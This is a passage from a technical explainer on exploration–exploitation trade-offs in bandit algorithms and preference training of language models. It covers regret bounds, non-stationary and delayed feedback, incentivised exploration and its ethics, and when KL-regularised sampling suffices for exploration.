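Given those 15 results and the initial beliefs, B's draw exceeds A's about 25% of the time, which is also the probability that B is better. The rule therefore tries each option with a probability equal to that option's probability of being the best.

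*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) shows how Thompson sampling avoids pointless trials. In its example, a learner has tried two options 1,000 times each, with success rates of 60% and 40%, and a third option five times, with two successes. Thompson sampling chooses the first option 82% of the time and the third 18%, and almost never chooses the second, which is practically certain to be worse than the first. ε-greedy would give the second and third options equal numbers of random trials.

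The learner can use the rule without knowing the gap or the number of rounds, but it needs initial beliefs and a model of how rewards arise. With complicated models, the learner usually has to approximate the draws. The first proof that the rule's regret grows only logarithmically came in 2012, long after the rule was introduced.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins worked out how much exploration even the best rule needs. Their bound covers any learner whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on all problems of the given type. This condition excludes a rule such as "always serve B", which loses nothing in our example but would fail badly if A were better.

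For yes-or-no rewards, the bound says that as T grows, regret divided by ln T can't stay below the sum, over all inferior options, of

(μ* − μ(a)) / KL(μ(a), μ*).

KL is the divergence that preference training uses to measure how far a model has moved, here applied to two acceptance rates:

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For our two styles, KL(0.6, 0.7) = 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.3), which is about 0.0226.

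The bound comes from comparing the real world with another in which B's rate is still 70% but A's is slightly higher than B's. Results for B can't distinguish these worlds, so the learner needs trials of A. Each acceptance of A multiplies the odds in favour of the real world by about 0.6/0.7, and each rejection by about 0.4/0.3. On average, one trial of A adds 0.0226 to the logarithm of the odds.

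If the learner gave up on A in the other world, its loss would grow in proportion to T. To keep the average loss small, it can accept only about a 1/T chance of that mistake, so it needs odds of about T to 1. For 10,000 users, the logarithm of those odds is 9.21. Dividing that by 0.0226 gives about 408 trials of A, which lose 41 acceptances. For a million users, the result is 612 trials and 61 lost acceptances.

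| Rule | Lost over 10,000 users | Lost over 1,000,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed 10% of random trials | about 50 | about 5,000 |
| 250 trials of each style, then commit | about 34 | over 900 |
| UCB with the standard bonus | about 90 | about 250 |
| Lai–Robbins formula | about 41 | about 61 |

The trial period beats the formula at 10,000 users for two reasons. We chose its length knowing the gap, so it isn't a rule that works on every problem. The bound is also asymptotic, so it describes growth as T becomes very large and guarantees nothing about the first 10,000 users. For 100 users, the formula would require 204 trials of A, which is impossible.

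Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, proved that regret in any bandit problem at first grows almost in proportion to time, while the learner can't yet tell the options apart. Logarithmic growth comes only later, and a service may never reach that stage, particularly if it has many options. In their simulations, the regret of some algorithms stayed well below the value given by the Lai–Robbins formula over any practical run length.

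The bound shows that a good learner can keep the losses from exploration small but cannot eliminate them. With a million users, the formula gives about six lost acceptances per 100,000 users. That figure assumes two options with fixed acceptance rates and immediate feedback from every user. A chat service rarely meets any of these conditions.

### Too many options to try

The Lai–Robbins bound adds up the expected losses from trying each inferior option. If the assistant had 100 styles, one with a 70% acceptance rate and 99 with 60%, the formula would require about 61,000 trials of inferior styles over a million users, losing about 6,100 acceptances. Over 10,000 users it would require about 40,000 such trials, so the service would run out of users long before it could learn which style was best.

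Foster and Rakhlin explain that when the gaps between the options' average rewards could be any size, the best possible guarantee on regret grows as √(KT), where K is the number of options and T the number of rounds. A hundred times as many options means ten times as much regret in the worst case. This guarantee is useless for a language model with 10^470 possible responses, so the model has to use judgements of some responses to predict how people would judge others.

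A learner can explore less if it knows how the options are related. For problems in which similar options have similar rewards, *Lipschitz Bandits* (2014) proves a smaller lower bound on regret than the Lai–Robbins bound for unrelated options. Slivkins notes that such similarity supports inferences only from one option to its neighbours. If rewards are a linear function of known features, results for one option can reveal something about very different options. The guarantees then depend on the number of features and can hold even for infinitely many options, provided that the rewards really are linear in those features.

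Russo and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a commuter who must choose among 184,756 routes to work. The routes are made up of just 220 road segments, and each trip reveals the travel time on every segment along the way. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each segment's travel time, draws a time from each distribution, and takes the route with the lowest total. In simulations, it quickly approached the best possible travel time. ε-greedy learned far more slowly because it chose its exploratory routes at random.

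Generalising makes uncertainty harder to measure. A learner choosing between two unrelated styles can measure its uncertainty by counting trials. When it generalises to a response that nobody has judged, it has no trials to count, so it must estimate how much the judgements of other responses reveal about this one. If it overestimates this, it becomes too confident and stops exploring.

In the Thompson sampling example, B had a 25% chance of being chosen after two acceptances in five trials. If the learner mistakenly counted each result for both styles as ten independent results, perhaps because it had stored ten near-copies of each, B's chance would fall to about 1%, even though users had provided no new information. Conversely, a learner that underestimates how much it knows keeps testing answers it could safely rule out.

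Russo and colleagues tested a related mistake in another version of the commuting problem, where conditions such as the weather slowed many roads at once. A learner that treated delays on different roads as independent did substantially worse than one that accounted for their common causes. Optimistic rules and Thompson sampling both depend on good uncertainty estimates, which are much harder to get from a language model than from a table of counts.

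### When the best answer changes

The Lai–Robbins calculation assumes fixed acceptance rates, which lets exploration become very rare. A learner exploring at the minimum rate tries A on about one user in 226 around the 10,000th user, and one in 22,600 around the millionth. If A then became the better style, because tastes changed or new facts made B's answers outdated, the learner could take a very long time to detect the change. It would also have hundreds of old results suggesting that A was worse.

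Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, calculated the cost of such changes. They measure drift by V, the total over all rounds of the largest change in any option's average reward. Regret now means the loss compared with choosing whichever option is best in each round. They proved that for V between 1/K and T/K, no rule can guarantee worst-case regret below

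C · (K · V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

where C is a constant. They also found a rule that comes close to this limit. If V stays fixed, going from 10,000 users to a million multiplies the bound by about 22, compared with 1.5 for the Lai–Robbins formula. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and the average loss per user never disappears.

*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) gives a short derivation of the bound. For two styles, 10,000 users and a total drift of 1, the derivation divides the users into about 17 periods of 585. In each period, one style is about six percentage points better than the other, and the better style can switch between periods. With a gap this small, 585 users provide too little evidence to identify the better style reliably, so a new period may start before the learner has a good estimate.

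Drift also makes it harder to decide how much old data to keep. Using many past results reduces the effect of chance, but some of those results may be out of date. Discarding old data solves that problem but makes the estimates less precise, so the learner has to explore more.

A learner would need to keep trying other options even if all users reacted to a given answer in the same way. Zhang (2026) points out in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* that an unused option can improve while the reward of the option in use stays the same, and the learner can only notice this by trying the unused option again. Without noise, one trial reveals an option's current reward, so each check takes fewer trials. For a fixed total drift, worst-case regret over T rounds then grows as √T, compared with T^(2/3) when rewards are noisy.

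Zhang's analysis also shows when a learner can stop checking an option. Suppose the learner knows that no option's average can change by more than 0.04 in total, and that A's average is currently 0.1 below B's. Even if A's rose by 0.04 and B's fell by 0.04, A would still be behind, so the learner could safely drop it.

But the operator has to know the limit on drift in advance. Zhang proved that for noise-free rewards, a single rule used for every limit can have far higher regret than rules designed for each one. In the worst case, the ratio of their regrets grows at least as fast as the fourth root of T/K. An operator can rarely put a reliable limit on how much users' tastes will change, and the assistant may itself change what its users want.

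### Late and missing feedback

Delayed feedback is often less harmful than drift. If each reaction arrives 500 users late, the assistant must choose for about 500 users before it learns anything. Choosing at random for them loses about 25 acceptances, and this loss doesn't grow however long the service runs.

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that delay generally adds a separate term to regret when rewards are random draws from fixed distributions, but it multiplies regret when rewards can change arbitrarily, as if an opponent were choosing them.

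Delay can add more regret when a learner generalises between options. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (2026) studies delays whose average length depends on the option. For unrelated options, the extra regret grows with the longest average delay. When rewards are a linear function of features, the extra regret also grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so 100 dimensions can make it ten times larger.

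A missing response can also be ambiguous. In the model studied in *Linear Bandits with Stochastic Delayed Feedback* (2018), the learner records a zero until a positive response arrives, so a zero may mean "no" or "not yet". Suppose users accept style B only after testing the answer, and 20% of those acceptances arrive after the assistant has stopped waiting. B's recorded acceptance rate is then 56% instead of 70%, below A's 60%. Unless the learner corrects for the delay, more trials would strengthen its wrong conclusion that A is better.

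Feedback that never arrives increases the loss from exploration throughout the life of the service. Suppose a random 1% of users react, while everyone else still benefits or suffers from the answer they get. Each trial of A then provides, on average, a hundredth as much evidence. Over a million users, the Lai–Robbins formula gives about 61,000 required trials of A instead of 612, and a loss of about 6,100 acceptances instead of 61.

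## Why is it hard to explore on real people?

Real people can refuse, leave or object, but the rules in the previous section assume that a learner can give any option to any user. According to *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020), a user who explores bears all of the downside, while many later users share the benefits. In our two-style example, about 408 of the first 10,000 users have to get style A so that everyone else can rely on B.

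### Recommendations that people can refuse

The navigation app Waze can learn how fast a road is only if some of its drivers take it. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) reports that Waze's president admitted to sometimes recommending a route because the company had no information about it. Drivers can ignore such advice, or delete the app if they get too much of it, so Waze has to limit how often it "sacrifices" one driver for the rest.

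Kremer and colleagues asked how much a planner, such as the app, can achieve by controlling information alone. In their example, two options have fixed but unknown payoffs, and every value in each option's range is equally likely. The first pays between −1 and 5, or 2 on average, and the second pays between −5 and 5, or 0 on average. The first user picks the first option. If the planner publishes the result, the second user tries the second option only if the first paid less than 0, which happens one time in six, and otherwise nobody ever tries it.

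Suppose the planner instead keeps the result private and recommends the second option whenever the first paid less than 1, which happens one time in three. A user who gets this recommendation can infer only that the first option pays between −1 and 1. The average of that range is 0, the same as the second option's, so the user has no reason to refuse, and the planner can explore twice as often. But in half of these cases the first option pays between 0 and 1. The user then gives up 0.5 on average by following the advice, and would have refused it after seeing the record.

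The planner can more easily get the third user to explore. A recommendation of the second option may mean that the second user tried it and did well, or that the third user would be the first to try it. The user can't tell which, but following the recommendation is still worthwhile because the gain in the first case makes up for the loss in the second. Kremer and colleagues proved that in problems of this kind only a limited number of users have to explore, however many come later.

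*Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) extends the idea to noisy results by hiding a little exploration in a lot of exploitation. Suppose an assistant recommends style A or B but lets the user choose. Users believe that A's acceptance rate is equally likely to be 40% or 80%, and that B's averages 50% whatever A's is. The assistant has learned A's rate from early users and told nobody. If the rate is 40%, the assistant recommends B to everyone. If it is 80%, the assistant recommends B to a random 10% of users to learn about B.

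A user who knows this policy can work out that 10 out of 11 recommendations of B come from the first case. Following one raises the expected acceptance rate by about 6 percentage points, so a sensible user complies. The assistant could explore on up to a third of users in the second case before users had reason to refuse. But if A's rate really is 80%, everyone who gets the recommendation is a test subject. Complying is reasonable only because they don't know A's rate, and it lowers their expected acceptance rate by 30 points.

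These schemes require users to know the policy, believe that the operator will stick to it and calculate the odds correctly. Slivkins notes that people may dislike being singled out for exploration, or may not want to follow advice without evidence. Sometimes no recommendation can persuade users to try B, as when A's worst possible rate is still above B's expected rate. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) describes the problem as "hopeless for some priors", meaning some initial beliefs.

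Exploration is also harder when users have information from outside the planner's recommendations. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro, 2026) considers a first option with a fixed payoff between 0 and 1, and a second that pays 1 with probability 40% and otherwise nothing. Half of the users privately see the whole history, and the planner doesn't know which half. If the first option pays 0.7, an informed user recognises any recommendation of the second as a trial and refuses. The only advice that every recipient would want to follow is therefore to stay with the first option. Chakarov and colleagues show that messages other than plain recommendations can solve the problem in this example, but they also construct cases where no message works.

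*Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) proposes a platform that requires less trust from users because it shows them real reviews and makes no recommendation. The platform divides early users into small focus groups, and each person sees only the earlier reviews from their own group. By chance, some groups have bad experiences with one option and switch to the other, while other groups do the opposite. Almost all later users then see the combined reviews. Greedy learners tend to be misled by a few early results, which is useful here because different groups are misled in different directions.

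The focus groups have to be independent, since a few early reviews that everyone can see could push every group towards the same mistake. The platform must also decide whose reviews each person will see before any reviews exist, so it can't select them to make an option look better, and users can trust what they read. The simplest version has regret of about T^(2/3), the same as a fixed trial period. With a more elaborate arrangement of groups, regret grows as slowly as it does for the best bandit algorithms. Members of the focus groups are still worse off, because they choose with less information than the platform could have given them.

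An operator can also pay people to explore. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) cites results for linear rewards in which total payments need to grow only as about the square root of the number of users, so a hundred times as many users require about ten times the budget.

A chat service can usually explore without its users' agreement, because it chooses the answer and they see it before they can object. After a poor answer, they can still ask again, trust the service less or stop using it. These models don't predict how many poor answers people will tolerate, so that has to be measured.

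### Who gets the trial answers?

Even a small total loss can be unfair if it always falls on the same people. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a route planner and two bridges. Of every 10,000 drivers, 9,500 belong to a majority who can reach only the top bridge. Of the 500 in the minority, 475 can reach only the bottom bridge and 25 can use either, so the planner can explore only on those 25.

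Suppose the planner uses an optimistic rule such as UCB. After 10,000 drivers, it has at least 9,500 results for the top bridge and as few as 475 for the bottom one. Under the standard formula, the uncertainty bonus is about 0.04 for the top bridge and 0.20 for the bottom, so the planner tends to send the 25 over the bottom bridge. If it served only the minority, it would have plenty of results for the bottom bridge and hardly any for the top, so it would tend to send the same 25 over the top bridge.

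If the top bridge is better, the majority's presence makes the minority worse off, even though it gives the planner far more data. It helps the minority if the bottom bridge is better. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always do about as well for the minority as the better of the two arrangements, with the majority present or absent, because the planner can't reliably tell which situation it is in.

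The gap between the bridges in this example is set at 1/√T, or 0.01 for 10,000 drivers, so sending all 25 the wrong way loses only 0.25 in total. But the whole loss falls on one driver in 400. The problem nearly disappears when users are varied enough for a greedy learner to succeed. Greedy learning then serves the minority almost as well as any algorithm could, with or without the majority's data.

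### Experiments without consent

Thomke (2020) reported in *Companies Are Running Experiments on Millions of Users Every Year* that Microsoft, Amazon, Booking.com, Facebook and Google each ran more than ten thousand online experiments a year, with millions of users in each.

Research institutions must review experiments on people, including the procedures for informed consent. *The Ethics of Online Controlled Experiments (A/B Testing)* (Polonioli, Ghioni et al., 2023) points out that companies that run A/B tests don't have to meet the same standards. Some tests go through internal review, but ethics review is rare. Polonioli and colleagues want companies to adopt four principles from medical ethics: respect people's choices, treat them fairly, do them no harm and do them good. Critics object that these principles provide no general way to settle conflicts between them. Exploration creates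 such a conflict because it does some people a little harm for the good of others.

Automation makes oversight harder. In *Exploring or Exploiting?* (October 2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues warned that companies were trying out autonomous experimentation on a massive scale without paying enough attention to its particular risks. They considered this urgent because many people depend on the services involved, such as transport and healthcare. In an A/B test, someone defines two variants and an end date, and a reviewer can inspect both variants beforehand. A bandit algorithm chooses what to try on each user and may never stop. If the options are a language model's responses, the user may be the first person to read the response being tried.

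Asking for consent before every trial would solve the ethical problem but create practical ones. The recommendation schemes described above would fail, because users who know that a recommendation is a trial have a reason to refuse it. Asking could also change how people react to the answer. Consent to a general policy is easier to combine with learning, and the theory of those schemes already assumes that users know the policy. Polonioli and colleagues mention a proposal for a consent tool like the ones websites use for cookies. But if many people opted out, the service would learn only about those who stayed in, and those who opted out would still benefit from the trials.

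Refusing to experiment can harm users too. Across 10,000 users, a greedy assistant stuck on style A loses about 24 times as many acceptances as the Lai–Robbins formula gives for one that explores. Users didn't consent to those losses either, and the losses are easy to miss because the service has no group of users who get B. This is a strong argument for experimenting when a bad answer wastes a minute of the user's time. It is much weaker when one trial can do serious damage, because better answers for thousands of later users don't make up for the harm to someone who acted on dangerous medical advice. An operator should keep such answers out of the trials, however informative they would be.

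### Keeping performance above a baseline

An operator may accept some exploration but insist that the service never does much worse than it does now. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) studied this requirement in *Conservative Bandits*. The learner has a baseline option and must always keep its total reward above a fixed share of what the baseline alone would have earned by then.

Suppose style A is the baseline, with its known acceptance rate of 60%, and the operator tolerates a 5% shortfall. Total acceptances must then stay at or above 57% of users served. The learner has no data on B at first, so it has to allow for everyone rejecting it. Each user who gets A adds a surplus of 0.03 acceptances, and a trial of B could use up 0.57. The learner must therefore serve A to 19 users before it can try B once.

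The limit restricts trials of B less as results come in, because the learner can then assume that B will get at least some acceptances. Suppose B's average stays at its true value of 70%, and the learner allows for an error of √(2 ln T / n) after n trials, with T at 10,000. The learner then has to serve A to about 1,200 users before the limit stops restricting trials of B. Since B is better, this caution loses about 120 acceptances. If the operator tolerates a shortfall of only 1%, the learner has to serve A to about 7,200 users and loses about 720 acceptances, which is most of what the service would lose by never trying B.

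Wu and colleagues proved that limiting the shortfall adds a term to regret that hardly grows with the number of users but is inversely proportional to the tolerated shortfall. A strict limit therefore adds less regret per user in a large service than in a small one. The limit applies only to the total shortfall, however, so it doesn't protect the individual who gets a bad trial answer.

### What live experiments have found

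Companies often have a more practical reason not to explore, which is that ordinary A/B tests tend to show its drawbacks and miss its benefits. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, explain why this happens on a video platform. If the recommender shows new videos to one group of users and some turn out to be good, it starts showing those to the control group too. Both groups then get the good videos, but only the first group had to be shown the bad ones to find them.

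Su and colleagues at Google solved this by dividing the videos as well as the users on one of the largest short-form video platforms. In such a design, one 5% of users might see only one 5% of the videos, and another 5% of users only a different 5%. The control group got the usual recommendations. For the other group, the recommender reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video had received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for those slots.

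The researchers then counted how many videos succeeded after losing the help:

| Positive reactions after the help ended | Period | Change in number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

Exploration had therefore found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The gap between the groups also widened over time, because creators in the exploring group made more videos that later found an audience.

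To test whether viewers benefit from a larger choice of videos, Su and colleagues ran a four-week experiment that randomly hid part of the catalogue from some users. They used a model trained on survey answers to predict which users were satisfied. The number of satisfied daily users fell, and the drop was larger when more videos were hidden and grew over time. They infer that enlarging the catalogue should raise satisfaction. This is plausible, but they tested removing videos rather than adding them, and they acknowledge that the benefit of adding more may level off.

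They also tested a form of Thompson sampling directly, applying it to the scores that the recommender's neural network predicted for each video. In a six-week test on 0.3% of traffic, with a control group of the same size, positive reactions to new videos rose by 1.2% to 2.6%, depending on how recent the videos were. The number of satisfied daily users also rose, so exploration did no visible harm in the short term. The model's uncertainty was greater for new and unpopular videos but differed little between active and occasional users, which suggests that neither group received most of the exploratory recommendations.

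A four-week test on Facebook Watch, another video service, had a similar result. The test, described in *PIE* (2023), used separate groups to distinguish the effect of seeing exploratory videos from the effect of getting recommendations from a model that has learned from them, since the two usually occur together. Users who experienced both formed 3.5% more strong connections with creators than users who experienced neither.

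The evidence from video platforms applies only partly to chat services. Once a platform finds a good video, it can show it unchanged to millions of people, whereas a good chat response fits one request and helps with others only if the model generalises from it. Viewers can also skip a bad video in a second, but someone may rely on a bad answer without noticing that it is bad.

### Translation services that did not explore

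Because exploration was risky, some commercial translation systems did not explore at all and showed only the translation with the highest estimated probability. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) studied how to learn from the records of these systems in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*.

Engineers can normally use an old policy's records to estimate how well a new policy would do. If the new policy would show a translation twice as often as the old one did, they count that translation's reward double. This works only if the old policy gave every relevant translation some chance of appearing. If it always showed the same one, the records contain no feedback on the others, and a simple learning method can fail badly.

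Suppose users scored the translation of one sentence 0.9 and the translation of another 0.2, and the new system gives each translation a probability of 50%. The average of score times probability is 0.275. The system can double this to 0.55 by raising both probabilities to 100%, even though the second translation is bad. Dividing by the average probability removes this false gain, because the result is 0.55 in both cases. The system can then improve the result only by favouring the translation with the higher score. In experiments with simulated feedback, Lawrence and colleagues used corrections of this kind to improve translations by up to 2 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations.

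The corrected method has to rely on other sentences with similar words and phrases to work out which translation users would have preferred to a bad one, much as a greedy learner depends on variety among its users.

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) tested learning from real feedback at the online marketplace eBay, where the quality of the feedback was a problem even before the lack of exploration. Users' five-star ratings of translations were too unreliable to produce a significant improvement, but feedback inferred from what users did when searching for products across languages did improve the system.

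## Is a language model's own randomness enough exploration?

A language model samples its responses at random, unlike a translation system that always shows its most probable output. The language model therefore sometimes gives a less probable response, even without any instruction to explore. Xie and colleagues call this *passive exploration*. In *deliberate exploration*, the learner picks responses because a judgement on them would be informative.

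Whether passive exploration is enough depends on β, the strength of the KL penalty, and on how often the reference model already gives good answers. This is why two proofs that seem to conflict can both hold. Xie and colleagues proved that passive exploration can fail for a very long time, even with only two possible responses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that it can limit regret to logarithmic growth in the number of rounds.

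### When the better answer is rare

The negative result is about online DPO, in which the current model generates both responses in each pair and developers repeatedly retrain it with DPO on all the comparisons collected so far.

The proof uses one prompt and two responses. The better response has a reward of 1 and the other ½, so a person comparing them would choose the better one 62% of the time. The reference model gives the better response with probability exp(−1/(8β)), which is about once in 518 samples when β is 0.02.

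Until the model samples the better response, both responses in every pair are the same. A judge who compares a response with itself provides no information, and the DPO loss on such a pair is the same for every model, so training doesn't change the model. The next round therefore has the same small chance of producing the better response.

This can go on for up to

½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds.

After the model has produced exp(1/(8β)) samples, two per round, the chance that none of them was the better response is still about 37%. Reaching that many samples takes about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when β is 0.01, because halving β squares the number of samples needed.

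The loss in the meantime is large. Call the quantity that training maximises, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, the *penalised score*. The stuck model scores about 0.5. A model that always gave the better response would earn a reward of 1 and pay a KL charge of 0.125, so it would score 0.875. The stuck model is therefore about 0.37 behind in every round. (The formal result guarantees a gap of at least ⅛.)

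The model in this example fails even though it trains on its own latest responses throughout, so fresh data doesn't solve the problem. Xie and colleagues stress that this differs from the familiar complaint that offline DPO suffers from stale data. Offline DPO and a version of DPO that collects comparisons in large batches also fail in the example, because all three methods depend on the reference model to produce the better response.

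The example is a worst case, built so that the better response becomes rarer as β shrinks. The result also applies only when β is below about 0.087, and Xie and colleagues set β to 0.1 in their own experiments.

### Why greedy sampling can succeed

Wu and colleagues studied an algorithm that is nearly as simple. In each round it draws one response from the current model and one from the frozen reference model, and a person picks the better one. The algorithm then estimates the rewards from all the comparisons so far and adopts the policy that would be optimal if those estimates were exact. It is greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty.

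In an ordinary bandit problem a greedy learner can abandon a good option permanently, but the KL penalty prevents this. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1. In symbols, the optimal policy under the penalty is

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses. Each exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and Z is an average of such numbers, so it lies in the same range. Dividing one by the other gives

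exp(−1/β) ≤ π(y) / π_ref(y) ≤ exp(1/β).

No response's probability can therefore rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(1/β). When β is 1, that factor is 2.7, so a response that the reference model gives 1% of the time keeps a probability between 0.37% and 2.7%, however badly the learner misjudges it. The best policy without the penalty would pick the same response every time, but the penalty keeps the learner sampling every response that the reference model can give, so new comparisons eventually correct a mistaken estimate.

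This explains why the learner can't get stuck permanently, but not why its regret, the total shortfall in penalised score, is so low. The penalised score is almost flat near its maximum, so a small error in the estimated rewards reduces it by only about the square of that error.

Suppose the reference model gives two responses equally often, their rewards differ by 0.5, and β is 1. The best policy gives the better response 62% of the time. A learner that estimates the difference as 0.3 gives it 57% of the time and loses 0.0048 per round. If the estimate is 0.4, the error is half as large and the loss is 0.0012, a quarter as much.

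After t comparisons, the squared error is roughly proportional to 1/t. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T, which explains the logarithm. In an ordinary bandit problem, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√t, so the total can grow as √T.

The full bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is of the order of

exp(1/β) · d · ln(N · T/δ).

N is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The *eluder dimension*, d, measures how often estimates that fit all the earlier data can still be wrong about a new response. Wu and colleagues proved the same kind of bound without assuming the Bradley–Terry model, so their bound doesn't require each response to have a single score.

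The only test of the method was a small simulation with six possible responses and β set to 1. Greedy sampling did about as well as methods that explore on purpose, with slightly higher regret.

### How both results can be true

The factor exp(1/β) in that bound is harmless in the simulation, where it is 2.7. For smaller values of β it becomes enormous.

| β | Largest possible change in a response's probability, exp(1/β) | Rounds that online DPO can stay stuck, ½ · exp(1/(8β)) |
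|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | result does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | result does not apply |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10^8 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10^21 | 260 |
| 0.01 | 3 × 10^43 | 134,000 |

The factor appears because the learner collects data from one distribution of responses and needs accurate estimates for another. If the best policy gives some response 22,000 times as often as the reference model does, the learner may have hardly any data on that response.

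Wu and colleagues leave open whether the factor in their upper bound is necessary, and a large upper bound alone doesn't prove that greedy sampling is slow. The two-response example shows that something like the factor is necessary. Their algorithm can get stuck in the same way, because it also starts from the reference model and learns nothing while both responses are the same. With β at 0.01, it could lose about 50,000 in total over the first 134,000 rounds. The logarithm of 134,000 is only about 12, so the constant in front of the logarithm would have to be in the thousands. Logarithmic regret is thus compatible with a very long initial failure. It is still unknown whether the exponent has to be as large as 1/β, since the example only reaches 1/(8β).

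A small β is harmful only if the reference model rarely gives good responses. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, express this with a coverage coefficient, C. It is the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above the reference model's, so a low C means good coverage. They state the lower bound for online DPO, apart from constants, as

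number of judgements ≥ min{C, exp(R/β)},

where R is the range of the rewards. In the two-response example with β at 0.02, C is about 518. If the reference model gave the better response 10% of the time instead, C would be about 10 for any small β, and the response would probably appear within the first few rounds.

A strong penalty avoids the problem by lowering the target, which is less satisfying. If the reference model gives the better response once in 518 samples and β is 1, the best policy under the penalty gives that response only 0.32% of the time, up from 0.19%. A learner that never finds it loses just 0.0003 per round in penalised score, although its average reward is about half what it could be. Low regret in these theorems means the learner has come close to the best policy that stays near the reference model, so people may still be missing much better answers.

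Randomness is therefore enough when the penalty is strong, or when coverage is good and the learner keeps sampling from the reference model. Otherwise it may take impossibly long, and deliberate exploration has the better guarantee. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimistic learner that gets a score for each response instead of a comparison. Its regret is also logarithmic, but its bound grows in proportion to 1/β, which at β = 0.02 is a factor of 50 instead of 5 × 10^21.

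Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) compared greedy sampling with optimistic learning in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*. Their new bound for greedy sampling contains (1/β) · exp(2/β) instead of the eluder dimension, which appears in the bound for optimistic learners and can be very large for a flexible reward model. If we ignore constants and logarithms, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when exp(2/β) is smaller than the eluder dimension. For an eluder dimension of 1,000, this holds when β is above about 0.29.

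If the penalty is too weak for the number of rounds, no learning rule can benefit from it. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) considers K unrelated options and T rounds. Once 1/β exceeds √(T/K), the worst-case regret of any algorithm is about √(KT), the same as with no penalty. With 100 options and 10,000 rounds, this happens when β falls below 0.1. With a million rounds, the threshold drops to 0.01.

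These figures are illustrative, because they assume rewards between 0 and 1 and a real reward model has no fixed scale. How much training can change a response's probability depends on the range of the rewards divided by β. If the rewards for a prompt span 5 points, a β of 0.1 allows the same changes in probability as a β of 0.02 in the table. Real training also only approximates the optimal policy, so it may push a response's probability below the theoretical minimum. A developer therefore can't work out how long exploration will take from β alone.

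### If only the top-ranked answer counts

Logarithmic regret may also understate how quickly a greedy learner finds out what people like best. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, notes that the penalised score depends on the whole random policy, including the exact probabilities of second-rate responses. Many applications use the reward model only to pick one response from several. Kang therefore measures the reward lost by choosing the response the learner currently ranks first.

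By this measure, the total expected loss of greedy online learning stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. The main assumption is that, for every reward function the learner considers possible, the best response to a prompt beats all others by at least some fixed margin. An estimate that ranks the wrong response first is then wrong by a noticeable amount, and the chance of such an error falls exponentially as comparisons accumulate. The expected losses therefore shrink like the terms of a geometric series, so their sum is finite.

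Kang's limit does not grow with time, but it can still be very high because it depends exponentially on the penalty. For pairwise comparisons, it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is the largest distance between any reward and the reference model's average. If B is ½, the factor is 55 when β is 1 and about 2 × 10^17 when β is 0.1.

In Kang's simulation, the learner's first choice was almost always right well before round 100. The simulation kept β at ⅓ or higher, and its reference model gave each of six responses equally often, so coverage was excellent.

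The margin is also a strong assumption for text. Kang defends it by arguing that people can't reliably distinguish very small differences in quality. But a good answer usually has many rewordings that are about equally good, so no single response is clearly ahead. Choosing a slightly worse rewording would do little harm, so the practical conclusion may hold even where the theorem doesn't apply. A more serious problem is that the top-ranked response might be one the model almost never produces.

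### Rare answers take computing time

A company that trains on paid judgements wouldn't pay raters to compare 134,000 pairs of identical responses, because it could discard those pairs and wait for one whose responses differ. But it would still have to generate about 268,000 responses, on average, before the better one appeared.

Foster and colleagues therefore count judgements and samples separately. In their framework, each response has a list of features, and the difference in reward between two responses is a linear function of the difference in their features. The learner can discover a response's features only by sampling that response from a model.

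With deliberate exploration, the number of judgements needn't depend on coverage at all. The number of samples does. Foster and colleagues proved that when there are enough features, any learner must draw at least about

min{C, exp(1/(2β))}

samples, unless it asks for judgements on a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. This holds even if the learner may sample from any policy in the family it is training.

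The proof uses a problem in which one excellent response is hidden among many others. The learner can guess which policy would make that response likely, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of features. It can instead sample from the reference model until the response appears, which takes about C samples.

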